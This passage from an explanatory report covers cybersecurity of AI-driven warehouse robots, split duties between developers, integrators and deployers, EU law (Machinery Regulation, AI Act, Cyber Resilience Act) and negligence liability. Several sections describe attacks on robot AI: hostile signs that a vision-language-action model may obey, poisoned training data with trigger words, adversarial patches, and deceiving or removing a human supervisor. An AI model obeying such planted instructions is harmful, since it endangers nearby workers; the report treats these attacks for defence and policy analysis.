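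CISA recommends reviewing these plans at least every quarter and testing them at least once a year. NCSC adds that if the site cuts off remote support, the vendor may have to send someone in person, and the contract should already provide for that.

### Who does what in the warehouse

The table names one institution as mainly responsible for carrying out each control. It does not show who would be legally at fault if something went wrong.

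| Control | Main responsibility | What the others must do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate key for each robot, and signed updates | Developer | Deployer installs updates |
| Hardware limit on speed | Developer | Integrator checks that it suits the site |
| Safety zone sizes and speed limits | Integrator | Deployer reports new loads, layouts and walking routes |
| Network zones and firewall rules | Integrator | Developer lists every connection the robot needs; deployer keeps other equipment off the robots' network |
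| Changing default passwords and turning off unused wireless links | Integrator | Deployer checks at handover |
| Remote access for technicians | Deployer | Developer requests each session |
| Staff accounts | Deployer | Developer provides accounts with limited powers |
| List of AI components | Deployer | Developer and integrator declare what they supplied |
| Trial of each new model in a closed aisle | Deployer | Developer lets the deployer delay a model update |
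| Signs, labels and people in the aisles | Deployer | Developer explains how the model treats text it sees |
| Decision to stop or disconnect robots | Deployer | Integrator documents what works offline |
| Practice shifts without robots | Deployer | Integrator shows staff how to move a parked robot |

Almost every row in the table requires work from at least two institutions. For example, the integrator can choose a safe speed limit only for the loads and routes it knows about.

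### When each assumes another has acted

Robot manuals show how easily a task can be missed when responsibility is split between institutions. *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment*, from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, makes "the integrator or competent, qualified personnel" responsible for assessing cybersecurity risks. It requires a properly secured network with no inbound connections to the robot from neighbouring networks. It warns that some of the robot's communication interfaces can't authenticate or encrypt messages, and leaves the choice of countermeasures to whoever does the assessment.

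MiR makes mobile robots for factories and warehouses. Its *Evaluate cybersecurity* makes the "commissioner" responsible for connecting the robot to a secure network, and lists remote operation by outsiders among the possible results of unauthorised access. MiR's *System manufacturer* requires whoever designs the complete robot system, often an integrator, to assess its risks and write instructions for the end user.

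These demands are mostly reasonable, because a robot maker can't configure a customer's firewall. Universal Robots also builds in a fair amount of protection. Its newer software ships with network services turned off and has a separate password for safety settings. But customers may not do the tasks a manual assigns them.

Suppose the warehouse robot has an interface without a login. The developer relies on the manual's instruction to use a secure network. The integrator connects the robot to the logistics company's Wi-Fi and assumes that the company's IT contractor has isolated it. The contractor has never seen the robot's manual and treats the robot as another office device. The logistics company believes that the integrator has assessed the risks. A visitor on the same Wi-Fi could send commands to the robot's arm, although none of the four knowingly left it open.

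Extra services from the manufacturer can also leave security gaps. Universal Robots' *Implementing cyber security* states that the company is not responsible for security measures for its own product, myUR Monitoring, and leaves them to "competent, qualified personnel". A customer could easily assume that the robot's maker secures the monitoring service it provides.

Having a named person sign off each row of the table would help, but a test at handover is better evidence that the work was done. Before the logistics company accepts the installation, someone should try to reach a robot from the office network and the visitors' Wi-Fi, and to log in with the default passwords. This would take perhaps an hour and expose the gap in the example.

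### Can a person stop an attack in time?

Many companies will want a person to watch the robots and intervene if something goes wrong. Supervision of this kind prevents an injury only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(stop) < *t*(harm)

The first three terms are the times needed to notice the problem, choose a response and bring the machine to a safe state. The last is the time until someone gets hurt.

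Suppose an intruder has raised the warehouse robot's speed to 3 metres per second, and a supervisor takes 4 seconds to notice and press a stop button. The robot travels 12 metres in that time and another 3 metres while braking. It reaches a worker 6 metres away in 2 seconds, too soon for the supervisor to protect that worker, but the supervisor can still stop the other robots before they reach anyone else.

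Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, studied attacks that operators detect too late to recover from. Their program searched for such attacks on models of three test installations: a small factory, a chemical process and a water treatment system. In each scenario, the attacker changed speeds, valves or other settings within permitted limits. As soon as an alarm sounded, the attacker lost access, and the standard recovery procedure then began.

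In one water tank scenario, the alarm was set at 90 and the tank overflowed at 100. Recovery began at 96. The inlet valve took about 3 seconds to close while the level rose about 1.5 units a second, so the water reached roughly 96 + 3 × 1.5 = 100.5. The operator did everything correctly but started recovery about a third of a second too late to prevent the overflow.

Recovery failed or became unsafe in 392 of 517 scenarios (76%). In those cases, the median time left when the alarm sounded was 5 seconds in the factory, 7 in the water system and 18 in the chemical process. Stronger security settings reduced the failures to 111. Two existing attack detectors warned early enough in only 28% and 20% of the 392 cases.

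The program deliberately looked for attacks of this type, so the 76% doesn't measure the share of real attacks that would succeed. Two other attack-generating tools produced such attacks only 7% to 8% of the time. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model human improvisation. An experienced operator might find a way out that the manual doesn't mention, though there is little time to do so with 5 seconds left.

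One of their factory examples resembles the warehouse example. Two machines take turns using a kiln, and an attacker gradually speeds up one of them until the gap between their turns almost disappears. By the time the alarm sounds, slowing the machine gently would no longer prevent a collision, and stopping it abruptly could make it drop its load. A supervisor would have only a few seconds to choose between the two.

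The team also used a simulation to analyse a steam boiler at a working fertiliser plant. The recovery procedure failed there too, but a separate protection system shut the boiler down before it reached a dangerous state. The plant's engineers confirmed the problem and changed their guidance so that operators intervene earlier. The case supports leaving the fastest decisions to an independent safety system. It also shows that deployers can gain time by setting alarms to go off earlier, though this causes more false alarms.

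An attacker can also deceive the supervisor, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) counters this by estimating a factory robot's state from camera images, so that a monitoring system can compare the estimate with the robot's own data. The deployer then needs to protect the camera too, preferably by putting it on a separate network.

An attacker may target a robot's remote operator directly. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes attacks that delay the video, insert false images or make an operator who wears a headset feel sick. The robot could take over when the operator is impaired, but an attacker might trigger this handover to remove the human and then exploit the robot's less capable autonomous mode.

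CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI directly controls equipment, trouble can escalate before operators notice. People are better than a fixed program at many slower tasks, such as questioning an unexpected update, removing a strange sign from a shelf or deciding whether to disconnect the fleet service. The logistics company should plan its supervision around those tasks and shouldn't rely on a watching supervisor to protect a worker standing next to a robot.

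### A company without security staff

Under the joint guidance, a deployer should involve its chief executive, its head of information security, technical specialists and a cybersecurity team. A firm with two robots and a dozen employees has few of these people. It can't watch logs around the clock or search a VLA model for backdoors, and it has little power to change a vendor's contract.

The firm can still do the basics. MiR's recommended minimum includes a separate network segment, strict firewall rules, control over physical access to the robots, a review of user permissions and frequent backups of a system known to be good. MiR also tells customers to turn off the Wi-Fi access points that some of its older robots broadcast. An integrator or local IT contractor could probably do most of this in a day or two. The firm can then keep remote access off until a technician phones to ask for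 it.

NCSC accepts that organisations with limited resources can't do everything at once. It suggests prioritising by what a device does, whether a fail-safe exists, how long a change would take and whether attackers are currently active. For a small firm, this means starting with any robot strong enough to injure someone that has no independent safety controller.

Choosing the right product matters more for this firm than for a large one, because the firm will probably keep most of the robot's default settings. It should prefer a robot that starts with network services off and requires the owner to choose a password. It should also pay the integrator for a yearly check and post a one-page guide on the wall explaining how to stop the robots, which cable to unplug and whom to call.

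A deployer that can't secure a robot can put it behind a fence with a gate that cuts power to the motors when it opens. A fence needs no software updates, and a hijacked robot behind it is much more likely to damage goods than people. If a job requires people and robots to share a space, a deployer that can't secure a powerful robot there should do the job without one.

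## Where is the duty already law?

The European Union has made much of the cybersecurity duty law, although most of it has yet to take effect. Makers of connected products have had to report certain attacks since 11 September 2026. From 20 January 2027, they must design new machines to withstand foreseeable malicious interference, and from 11 December 2027, they must deal with security flaws for years after a sale. Rules on attacks against the AI in a machine come last, and the European Commission still has to write them.

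These laws are EU regulations, so they directly bind companies in every member state. They apply to products sold in the EU, including robots from China or the United States.

### Malicious interference as a safety requirement

The law closest to the argument from physical safety is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It covers most machines with powered moving parts, including industrial robots. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. That directive required control systems to withstand external influences but did not mention attackers.

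Annex III of the new law contains the health and safety requirements for machines. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation".

This is very close to The Public Voice's derivation. The resemblance shows that the inference works as a legal rule, though not that legislators borrowed from the Guidelines. Like the inference, the rule doesn't cover a theft that creates no hazardous situation.

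Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, is more specific:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The maker must identify the software and data that are critical to meeting the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption.
- Hardware that carries signals or data to such software needs adequate protection too.
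- The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely.
- The machine must collect evidence when someone intervenes in its software or changes its settings.

In the warehouse, the speed limit and the depth of the scanner's inner zone are critical data of this kind.

Other parts of section 1.2.1 correspond to attacks researchers have demonstrated. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone gives the stop command. A machine must not drop what it is holding, and the loss of a wireless connection must not create a hazardous situation. A robot with a flaw like the one in the Vision 60, which let an attacker disconnect the operator, would be unlikely to meet these rules unless it had another reliable way to stop.

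### How far the wording stretches

A misleading sign fits section 1.2.1 better than section 1.1.9, because a visitor who tapes one to a shelf is making a malicious attempt from outside but doesn't corrupt the robot's software or stored data. The required evidence of interventions would therefore probably not show the attack. The maker must enable a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload, but the log's only legal purpose is to show a national authority that the machine complies. An investigator would need other records to find out what the camera captured.

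The Regulation doesn't define "third parties", so a maker might argue that section 1.2.1 doesn't cover insiders, such as a technician who is authorised to work on the robot. Section 1.1.9 isn't limited to third parties, and a technician who secretly raises the robot's speed limit has intentionally corrupted critical data.

Neither section requires perfect security. Protection must be "adequate", and control systems must withstand attacks "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks". A maker that can't fully meet a requirement given the state of the art must come as close as possible. A developer could invoke this rule by arguing that no known method guarantees a VLA model will never obey a hostile sign.

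That argument would be weaker for a collision with a worker. The European Union requires makers to remove hazards through design where they can, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risk. Separate safety controllers already exist, so a maker that left one out could not easily argue that the state of the art prevented a safer design.

The Machinery Regulation requires a risk assessment that covers the machine's intended use, its foreseeable misuse, and the severity and probability of injury, but it does not prescribe a method of threat modelling. A maker could use the eight-step method, though it would have to explain any probability it assigned to an attack. The assessment also concentrates on what the maker can foresee when it puts the machine on the market. This works better for a guard rail than for attackers' skills, because an estimate of those skills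 may be out of date within months.

### Who checks the machine, and who counts as its maker

For most machines, the maker does its own assessment and declares that the product complies. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions. An independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" if they perform a safety function. Annex I also lists devices that detect people and logic units that perform safety functions, but their makers can assess them without an independent body if they follow official standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

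The warehouse robot's scanner and safety controller belong on the less strict list if their makers sell them separately. The VLA model doesn't perform the safety function, so the robot's maker could probably assess the whole robot itself. If a maker obtains a certificate under an official EU cybersecurity scheme, authorities must presume that the machine meets sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 as far as the certificate covers them.

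An integrator legally becomes a manufacturer if it joins several machines into one working whole and sells the result under its own name. A company that changes a machine in a way its maker did not plan can also become a manufacturer, but only if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and requires new guards, new protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable and strong.

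A company can take on the manufacturer's legal duties by making a digital change to a robot. Suppose the logistics company retrains the VLA model to throw light parcels into a cage, which the maker never intended. If workers then need a new protective device that requires changes to the existing safety controls, the company takes on those duties for the modified robot. An ordinary model update that the maker had planned would not have this effect.

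The Regulation puts few duties on a deployer that only uses the machine. It lets member states set rules to protect workers during installation and use, so the deployer's duties depend more on national workplace law.

### Attacks on the AI itself

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, names attacks that the Machinery Regulation covers only in general terms. Article 15 (reproduced with its current dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*) applies only to high-risk AI systems. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance.

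Where appropriate, developers must include measures against these attacks:

| Term in Article 15 | What the attacker does | Example from robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulates the training data | Binghamton's trigger words |
| Model poisoning | Manipulates a ready-made part used in training | A backdoor in a model that the robot's maker adapts |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Supplies inputs that make the model err | A printed patch in front of a robot arm |
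| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts secret information | Theft of model weights |

Article 15 also mentions "model flaws" without describing them. By including confidentiality, it goes further than the argument from physical safety.

Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't mention prompt injection by name. It probably counts as an input designed to make the model err, even when a robot correctly reads a sign containing hostile instructions. It's less clear whether Article 15 covers jailbreaking by an authorised user, because the article refers to unauthorised third parties. A developer might still have to deal with such jailbreaking under the Act's separate risk management rules.

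The European Commission's *Article 15* again sets a standard that is less than absolute. It requires cybersecurity solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but gives no test for deciding when a robot meets that standard. Its summary states that cybersecurity "should be ensured", but the summary has no legal force. The article also asks the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but that sentence does not mention cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and argues that standards need to connect the legal terms with machine learning research. Until such standards exist, two competent developers could reasonably disagree about how many misleading signs a model must resist.

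### What changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI and changed how they apply to machinery. It took effect on 27 July 2026.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI start on two main dates. For uses listed in Annex III, they start on 2 December 2027. These uses include AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so this date applies to some industrial plants. For AI in products under the EU safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, the rules start on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates, from August 2026 and August 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

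The 2026 regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Under Section A, Article 15 and the other high-risk requirements would have applied directly. For high-risk AI in Section B products, only a few parts of the AI Act apply, and Article 15 is not one of them. The parts that apply are mainly the rule that classifies AI as high-risk, a provision on testing in real conditions and some final provisions.

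It would be misleading to conclude that the AI Act's security requirements no longer matter for machinery. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under powers given to it by a law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents member states' governments, can block them. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and must reflect:

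- the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15
- Article 17, on quality management
- Article 19, on keeping automatically generated logs
- Article 72, on monitoring products after their sale
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents.

Developers of machinery can therefore expect rules similar to Article 15, but under a different law and with wording the Commission has not yet settled. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the move as excluding technical obligations under the AI Act. This description is accurate about direct application but omits the replacement rules.

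### The robot may not be high-risk at all

The AI Act generally treats AI as high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires an independent assessment. For machinery, that requirement mainly concerns machine learning that performs a safety function. A camera system that uses machine learning to detect people and stop the robot would likely be high-risk. The warehouse robot's VLA model probably would not be, because a fixed program stops the robot.

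The new definition of a safety component adds to the confusion. It includes a part whose failure endangers people, which could easily describe a VLA model that moves heavy cartons. But under the European Union's explanatory text, AI intended solely for purposes such as automation or convenience has no safety function. Even if a court called the VLA model a safety component, the law might still not require an independent assessment.

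The Machinery Regulation's definitions also don't explain "self-evolving behaviour". A developer could argue that a model doesn't evolve by itself if its weights stay fixed after training. If that reading prevailed, even some learned safety functions might not need independent assessment.

Keeping AI out of the emergency stop is good engineering, but it may also mean that the future rules on poisoned data and misleading images don't cover the AI that chooses the robot's movements. The general duty in section 1.2.1 would still apply, and it would be the main rule covering dangers that the safety controller can't detect, such as a badly stacked carton above a worker.

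### Double regulation or lost protection?

The European Union moved machinery so that robot makers wouldn't have to satisfy two overlapping safety laws. It also cited the "specific nature of machinery" and the need for simpler rules. Under a single law, engineers can assess a robot arm's strength, software and AI together, and one authority can decide whether the result is safe. In *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, ERTICO welcomes the 2026 regulation as more proportionate and more consistent with sector-specific rules.

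EU legislators acknowledged in 2024 that the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act could address similar cybersecurity risks. A small firm would otherwise have had to show that it complied with the AI Act too.

But the 2026 regulation itself weakens the case for moving machinery out of Section A. Its explanatory text states that the AI Act complements product safety laws "without duplicating them", and that companies can already fit AI risks into their existing risk and quality procedures. For products that stayed in Section A, legislators chose a milder solution, letting the Commission limit individual AI Act duties where a product law gives equal or better protection. They could have done the same for machinery.

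Trade unions have a particularly strong reason to object, because the list of rules that the delegated acts must reflect leaves out Article 26, which puts duties on deployers of high-risk AI. Deployers must monitor the system, keep its logs, suspend its use if it may be dangerous and assign competent people to oversee it. Employers must also inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using high-risk AI in the workplace.

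National law may give workers similar protection, but the Commission doesn't have to put these duties into the machinery rules. A hospital that uses a high-risk surgical robot will still have these duties directly under the AI Act, while a factory that uses a high-risk industrial robot will not. It is hard to justify giving a factory worker a weaker right to know about the AI than a nurse.

Another risk is that the Commission finishes its delegated acts late, which would leave machinery with no direct equivalent of Article 15. If machinery had stayed in Section A, Article 15 would have applied to it automatically in August 2028. The EU has already postponed these rules once because supporting work was late.

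The case for giving developers a single machinery rulebook is fairly good, because they would otherwise have to meet two sets of design requirements. It doesn't justify leaving out deployers' duties, because the Machinery Regulation had no comparable duties for deployers. The Commission could reduce the damage by requiring makers to design for human oversight and give deployers clear instructions, but makers can't oversee robots in someone else's factory.

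### Fixing flaws after the sale

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) fills much of the gap that the Machinery Regulation leaves after a sale. It covers hardware and software whose expected use includes a connection to a device or network, as well as the maker's remote services if the product cannot perform one of its functions without them. Most fleet services for robots should meet this definition, which matters because the Shark flaw was in the cloud service, not in the vacuums.

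The main duties start on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer must assess cybersecurity risks, including risks to users' health and safety, and take the results into account at every stage from planning to maintenance. It must document the assessment and update it as appropriate during the product's support period. Of the EU laws that cover warehouse robots, this one comes closest to requiring manufacturers to keep a threat model up to date.

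Manufacturers must also check that components from other companies don't compromise the product's security. For the warehouse robot, these components include the VLA model that its manufacturer bought from another developer. Manufacturers must have a contact point for reports of flaws and a policy for handling them. Hypershell's refusal to accept reports about its exoskeleton would be very hard to reconcile with these rules.

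The support period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and it must last at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. If a maker expects a robot to work for 15 years, it can't normally stop supporting the robot after five. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends, so a logistics company can compare robots' support periods.

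The explanatory text states that makers should provide security updates without delay. SharkNinja took 141 days to fix the flaw in its cloud service. Some repairs need careful testing, but a delay that long would be hard to defend under this standard.

Breaches of the main duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2.5% limit applies once turnover exceeds €600 million.

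### Reporting has already started

The reporting duty is already in force, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A manufacturer must report a flaw in its product when it learns that an attacker has exploited the flaw. It must also report severe security incidents, such as an intruder putting hostile code into the system that sends out updates. Reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

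| Deadline | Flaw that attackers have exploited | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker learns of it | 24 hours after the maker learns of it |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the maker learns of it | 72 hours after the maker learns of it |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the fuller notification |

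The maker must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how they can protect themselves. A warehouse that receives such a warning can disconnect its robots before the maker has a fix ready.

These rules would probably not have forced Unitree, Shark or Yarbo to report the flaws that researchers found in 2026. The European Union excludes discoveries made through good-faith research from mandatory reporting, and there was no public evidence that criminals had used the flaws. The exclusion is reasonable, since a maker shouldn't have to treat every laboratory finding as an attack. But it means official reports will be of little use for estimating how many serious flaws exist, though they should eventually give better evidence of how often attackers use them.

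Makers will also report an attack only if they recognise it. If a robot injures someone and everyone assumes that a sensor failed, the 24-hour deadline never starts. The Machinery Regulation's requirement to collect evidence of software changes should help in some cases, but not when the attacker used a sign or an ordinary command, because neither changes the software.

The reporting duty covers products already on the market as well as new ones. The other duties apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A robot delivered in November 2027 could still be in use in 2042, and its maker would have to report an attack on it even though this law had never required the maker to provide updates.

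### The same robot on three dates

Suppose the warehouse robot's maker sells one robot in February 2027, another in January 2028 and another in September 2028.

A robot placed on the EU market in February 2027 must satisfy the Machinery Regulation, including its rules on malicious interference. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker must report attacks that exploit the robot's flaws but does not have to provide support. If the robot is placed on the market in January 2028, the maker must meet all the duties under that act, including the risk assessment and support period. By September 2028, the delegated acts on AI should also apply, but only if the robot contains high-risk AI.

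The Cyber Resilience Act might require some robot makers to consider attacks on AI from December 2027, almost eight months before the delegated acts must apply. Its explanatory text states that risk assessments for high-risk AI products should include data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Machinery can still contain AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, even though Article 15 no longer applies to it directly. But explanatory text guides how a law is interpreted and doesn't create a separate duty, so this earlier date is less certain than the dates in the articles.

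The AI Act has a more generous rule for existing designs. If a developer has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company could launch a medical robot in July 2028 and keep selling it for years. This avoids disrupting production, but it could discourage a company from making a major security improvement that would subject the product to the new rules.

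### Cars, aircraft and medical devices

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes several kinds of device that have their own rules. Mondaq's *Exclusions and Transitional Scope Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes these exclusions as "carefully drawn boundaries" rather than a general exemption from regulation.

A new car model needs official approval, called type approval, before it can be sold. The approval rules include UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity. Two- and three-wheeled vehicles have separate approval rules, to which the EU has added a requirement for protection against cyberattacks.

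The EU's medical device regulations set security requirements that devices such as insulin pumps must meet throughout their life. Unlike machinery, medical devices remain in Section A of the AI Act, so Article 15 will apply directly to high-risk medical AI from August 2028. A fitness tracker that isn't legally a medical device falls under the Cyber Resilience Act instead. In the United States, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers the cybersecurity of medical devices but not of warehouse robots.

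Certified aviation products are also outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules on AI safety components. That leaves more room for adaptation than applying Article 15 directly, which makes sense because any change to an aircraft's software can affect an existing safety approval.

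### Who is covered, and from when

The table covers the main EU rules. "Maker" means the manufacturer or, under the AI Act, the provider.

| Device | Law | Duty-holder | Required threat analysis | Duty after sale | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots and most other machinery | Machinery Regulation | Maker, or whoever substantially modifies the machine | Risk assessment, with protection against foreseeable malicious interference | No minimum period for security updates | 20 January 2027 |
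| Most connected products, including robots and vacuum cleaners | Cyber Resilience Act | Maker | Documented cybersecurity risk assessment | Handle flaws for at least five years, or for a shorter expected life | Reporting 11 September 2026; main duties 11 December 2027 |
| Machinery with high-risk AI | Delegated acts under the Machinery Regulation | Maker | Must reflect the AI Act, including Article 15 | Monitoring and incident reporting | By 2 August 2028 |
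| High-risk AI in critical infrastructure | AI Act | Maker; deployer has separate duties | Risk management, including attacks on the AI | Security throughout the system's life | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | Medical device regulations; AI Act if high-risk | Maker; deployer also has duties under the AI Act | Security risks and, if high-risk, attacks on the AI | Security throughout the device's life | Already in force; AI Act 2 August 2028 |
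| Cars | Vehicle type approval, including UN Regulation 155 | Maker | Cybersecurity risks to the vehicle | Continuing security under vehicle rules | Already in force |

Some devices are covered by only one of these laws, or by neither. The Machinery Regulation excludes machines designed specially for military or police use, while the Cyber Resilience Act excludes only products made or modified exclusively for national security or defence. The law might therefore require security updates for a robot dog designed for ordinary police work without requiring it to meet the machinery safety rules. A robot dog designed only for soldiers could be exempt from both laws.

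The Machinery Regulation also excludes many household appliances, probably including robot vacuums, and research machines built for temporary use in laboratories. The Cyber Resilience Act can still cover these products if a company sells them and they connect to a network. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover a robot that a company builds for its own warehouse and never supplies to anyone else, but the Machinery Regulation does, because it treats a company that makes a machine for its own use as a manufacturer.

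The largest gap in the law is in deployers' duties. The NIS 2 Directive, a separate EU law on cybersecurity, puts duties on many operators in sectors such as energy, water and health, but an ordinary warehouse may fall outside it. No EU law in the table requires such a warehouse to give its robots a separate network or close a technician's old account, even though either failure could make a compliant robot dangerous.

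The EU laws do not cover robots sold only in Great Britain, the United States or China, where national rules apply instead. In Northern Ireland, the Windsor Framework keeps certain EU product rules in force, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that Annex 2 of the Framework includes the Machinery Regulation. A robot maker could therefore face different legal duties for the same machine in Belfast and Liverpool.

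## Who is liable when a hacked device causes injury?

The attacker is liable, but victims often can't identify the attacker or collect money from them, so they usually seek compensation from the company that made the device or the one that was using it. A negligence claim depends on whether that company was careless. Under the EU's product liability rules, the injured person has to show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless.

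### Negligence, step by step

In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, a negligence claim has four parts. If a hijacked warehouse robot hits a worker, the worker must prove:

- **Duty:** the company owed the worker reasonable care. A robot's maker and the firm that runs it would normally both owe this to people working nearby.
- **Breach:** the company did less than a reasonable company would have done, for example by leaving a default password in place. A broken safety regulation can help to prove this.
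- **Causation:** the worker would have escaped injury if the company had taken care, and the link between the two is close enough for the law to hold the company responsible.
- **Damage:** the worker suffered a loss that the law recognises, such as a broken leg.

A hacker's involvement makes causation harder to prove, because the company can argue that a criminal's choice caused the injury. Courts tend to accept this argument if nobody could have foreseen such a crime, and to reject it if the risk of that crime was the reason the company had to take care. For example, a security firm that forgets to lock a building can't escape liability by arguing that the burglar caused the loss.

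The lawsuits over the attacks of 11 September 2001 tested this rule. The airlines argued that they had no duty to guard against suicidal crashes. Firehouse's *Judge Allows 9/11 Suits Against Airlines* reports that Judge Alvin Hellerstein disagreed in 2003, because airlines could foresee that a hijacked plane might crash and kill people on the ground, even if terrorists had never flown planes into buildings before. By the same reasoning, a robot maker need only be able to foresee that someone who takes over the robot could drive it into a worker.

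The claim against Boeing is the closest parallel to a claim against a developer. According to Quimbee's *In re September 11 Litigation*, the victims argued that the planes were defective because their cockpit doors could not keep hijackers out. Hellerstein let the claims against Boeing and the airlines go ahead, and Shannon reports that the defendants immediately appealed. The ruling did not decide whether any of them was at fault.

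Hellerstein later limited what counts as foreseeable. He held that American Airlines owed no duty to people harmed by the hijacking of another airline's plane, according to FindLaw. JURIST's *Federal judge grants summary judgment against 9/11 negligence claim* (2012) reports his ruling on a claim against United Airlines. United shared responsibility for a checkpoint in Portland that two of the hijackers passed through before flying to Boston. There they cleared another airline's security and hijacked that airline's plane, which hit one tower and led to the collapse of another building. Hellerstein held that this chain of events was outside United's "range of apprehension".

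A robot maker might benefit from the same limit if an intruder stole a Wi-Fi password from the robot, used it to enter a neighbouring factory's network and damaged a boiler there. The maker would have a much weaker argument if the intruder drove the robot into someone in the warehouse.

### How much care is enough?

A well-known test of reasonable care comes from the US appeal judge Hand (1947) in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. A tug's crew adjusted a barge's ropes in New York harbour, and the barge then broke loose. A tanker's propeller pierced it, and it sank with its cargo. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier.

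Hand held that the barge's owner should have kept someone on board during working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, even though other people had let the barge break loose. Their carelessness was foreseeable in a busy harbour.

Hand expressed the test as a formula. A company is careless if it omits a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident and *L* is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so *P* is best understood as the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability.

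Suppose the key switch that blocks network changes to the warehouse robot's safety settings costs €2,000 per robot per year, mainly because a technician has to visit to change a setting, and that an injury causes an average loss of €500,000. As in the earlier example, an intruder has a 1% chance each year of taking over the robot's main software. The switch cuts the chance of then reaching the safety controller from 25% to 1%. If every successful attack injures someone, the switch prevents an average of 0.01 × (0.25 − 0.01) = 0.0024 injuries per robot per year, or €1,200 in losses. That is less than the €2,000 cost, so the formula doesn't require the switch.

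The answer changes if attacks become cheaper and more people attempt them:

| Yearly chance of a break-in | Injuries prevented per robot per year | Loss prevented | Does the formula require the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0012 | €600 | No |
| 1% | 0.0024 | €1,200 | No |
| 2% | 0.0048 | €2,400 | Yes |
| 4% | 0.0096 | €4,800 | Yes |

The switch becomes necessary once the chance of a break-in exceeds about 1.7% a year. A maker that reasonably left out the switch in 2026 could be negligent if it still sells the same design in 2028, after AI has made robots much easier to hack. Hand made a similar point about barges, which need more care when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded.

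Repairs to a fleet service pass the test far more easily because each repair protects many robots. Suppose adding the ownership check missing from Unitree's cloud service would cost €50,000 and protect 10,000 robots. The check would then cost €5 per robot, so it would be worth adding if it prevented at least one €500,000 injury per 100,000 robots.

Ladkin's objection to measuring the likelihood of an attack also applies to *P*. Hand offered the algebra only to make the idea clearer and put no figures into it. A court can use the algebra better in reverse, by working out how likely an attack would have to be to justify a precaution and then considering whether a sensible company could have believed the real risk was lower. A maker might plausibly have believed that about the key switch, but hardly about the ownership check.

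### US lawsuits over hackable cars

US courts have rejected claims from car owners whose vehicles could be hacked but hadn't been. In *Cahen v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2017), the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by drivers who argued that carmakers had sold them insecure vehicles. A federal court can hear a claim only if the claimant has suffered a concrete injury or soon will. The drivers knew of no car that had been hacked outside a controlled test, so the court called the risk speculative. It also rejected their argument that they had overpaid, because they had no facts to show that their cars had lost value. The decision isn't binding in later cases.

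EPIC, which founded the coalition behind the Universal Guidelines, had supported the drivers. It argued in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2016) that violating someone's legal rights is an injury in itself, even without further harm. It also disputed that attacks had happened only in tests, citing reports of a hacker who disabled more than 100 cars and thieves who stole Jeeps with laptops. These reports weaken the court's factual premise, though neither describes someone taking over a moving car.

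The second major case followed Miller and Valasek's 2015 hack of a Jeep. Owners of similar vehicles sued Fiat Chrysler and Harman, which made the entertainment system. The first judge let the case proceed and certified three groups of owners in 2018, although he acknowledged that his view conflicted with *Cahen*. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case, as the Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Declines Connected Vehicle Lawsuit* describes.

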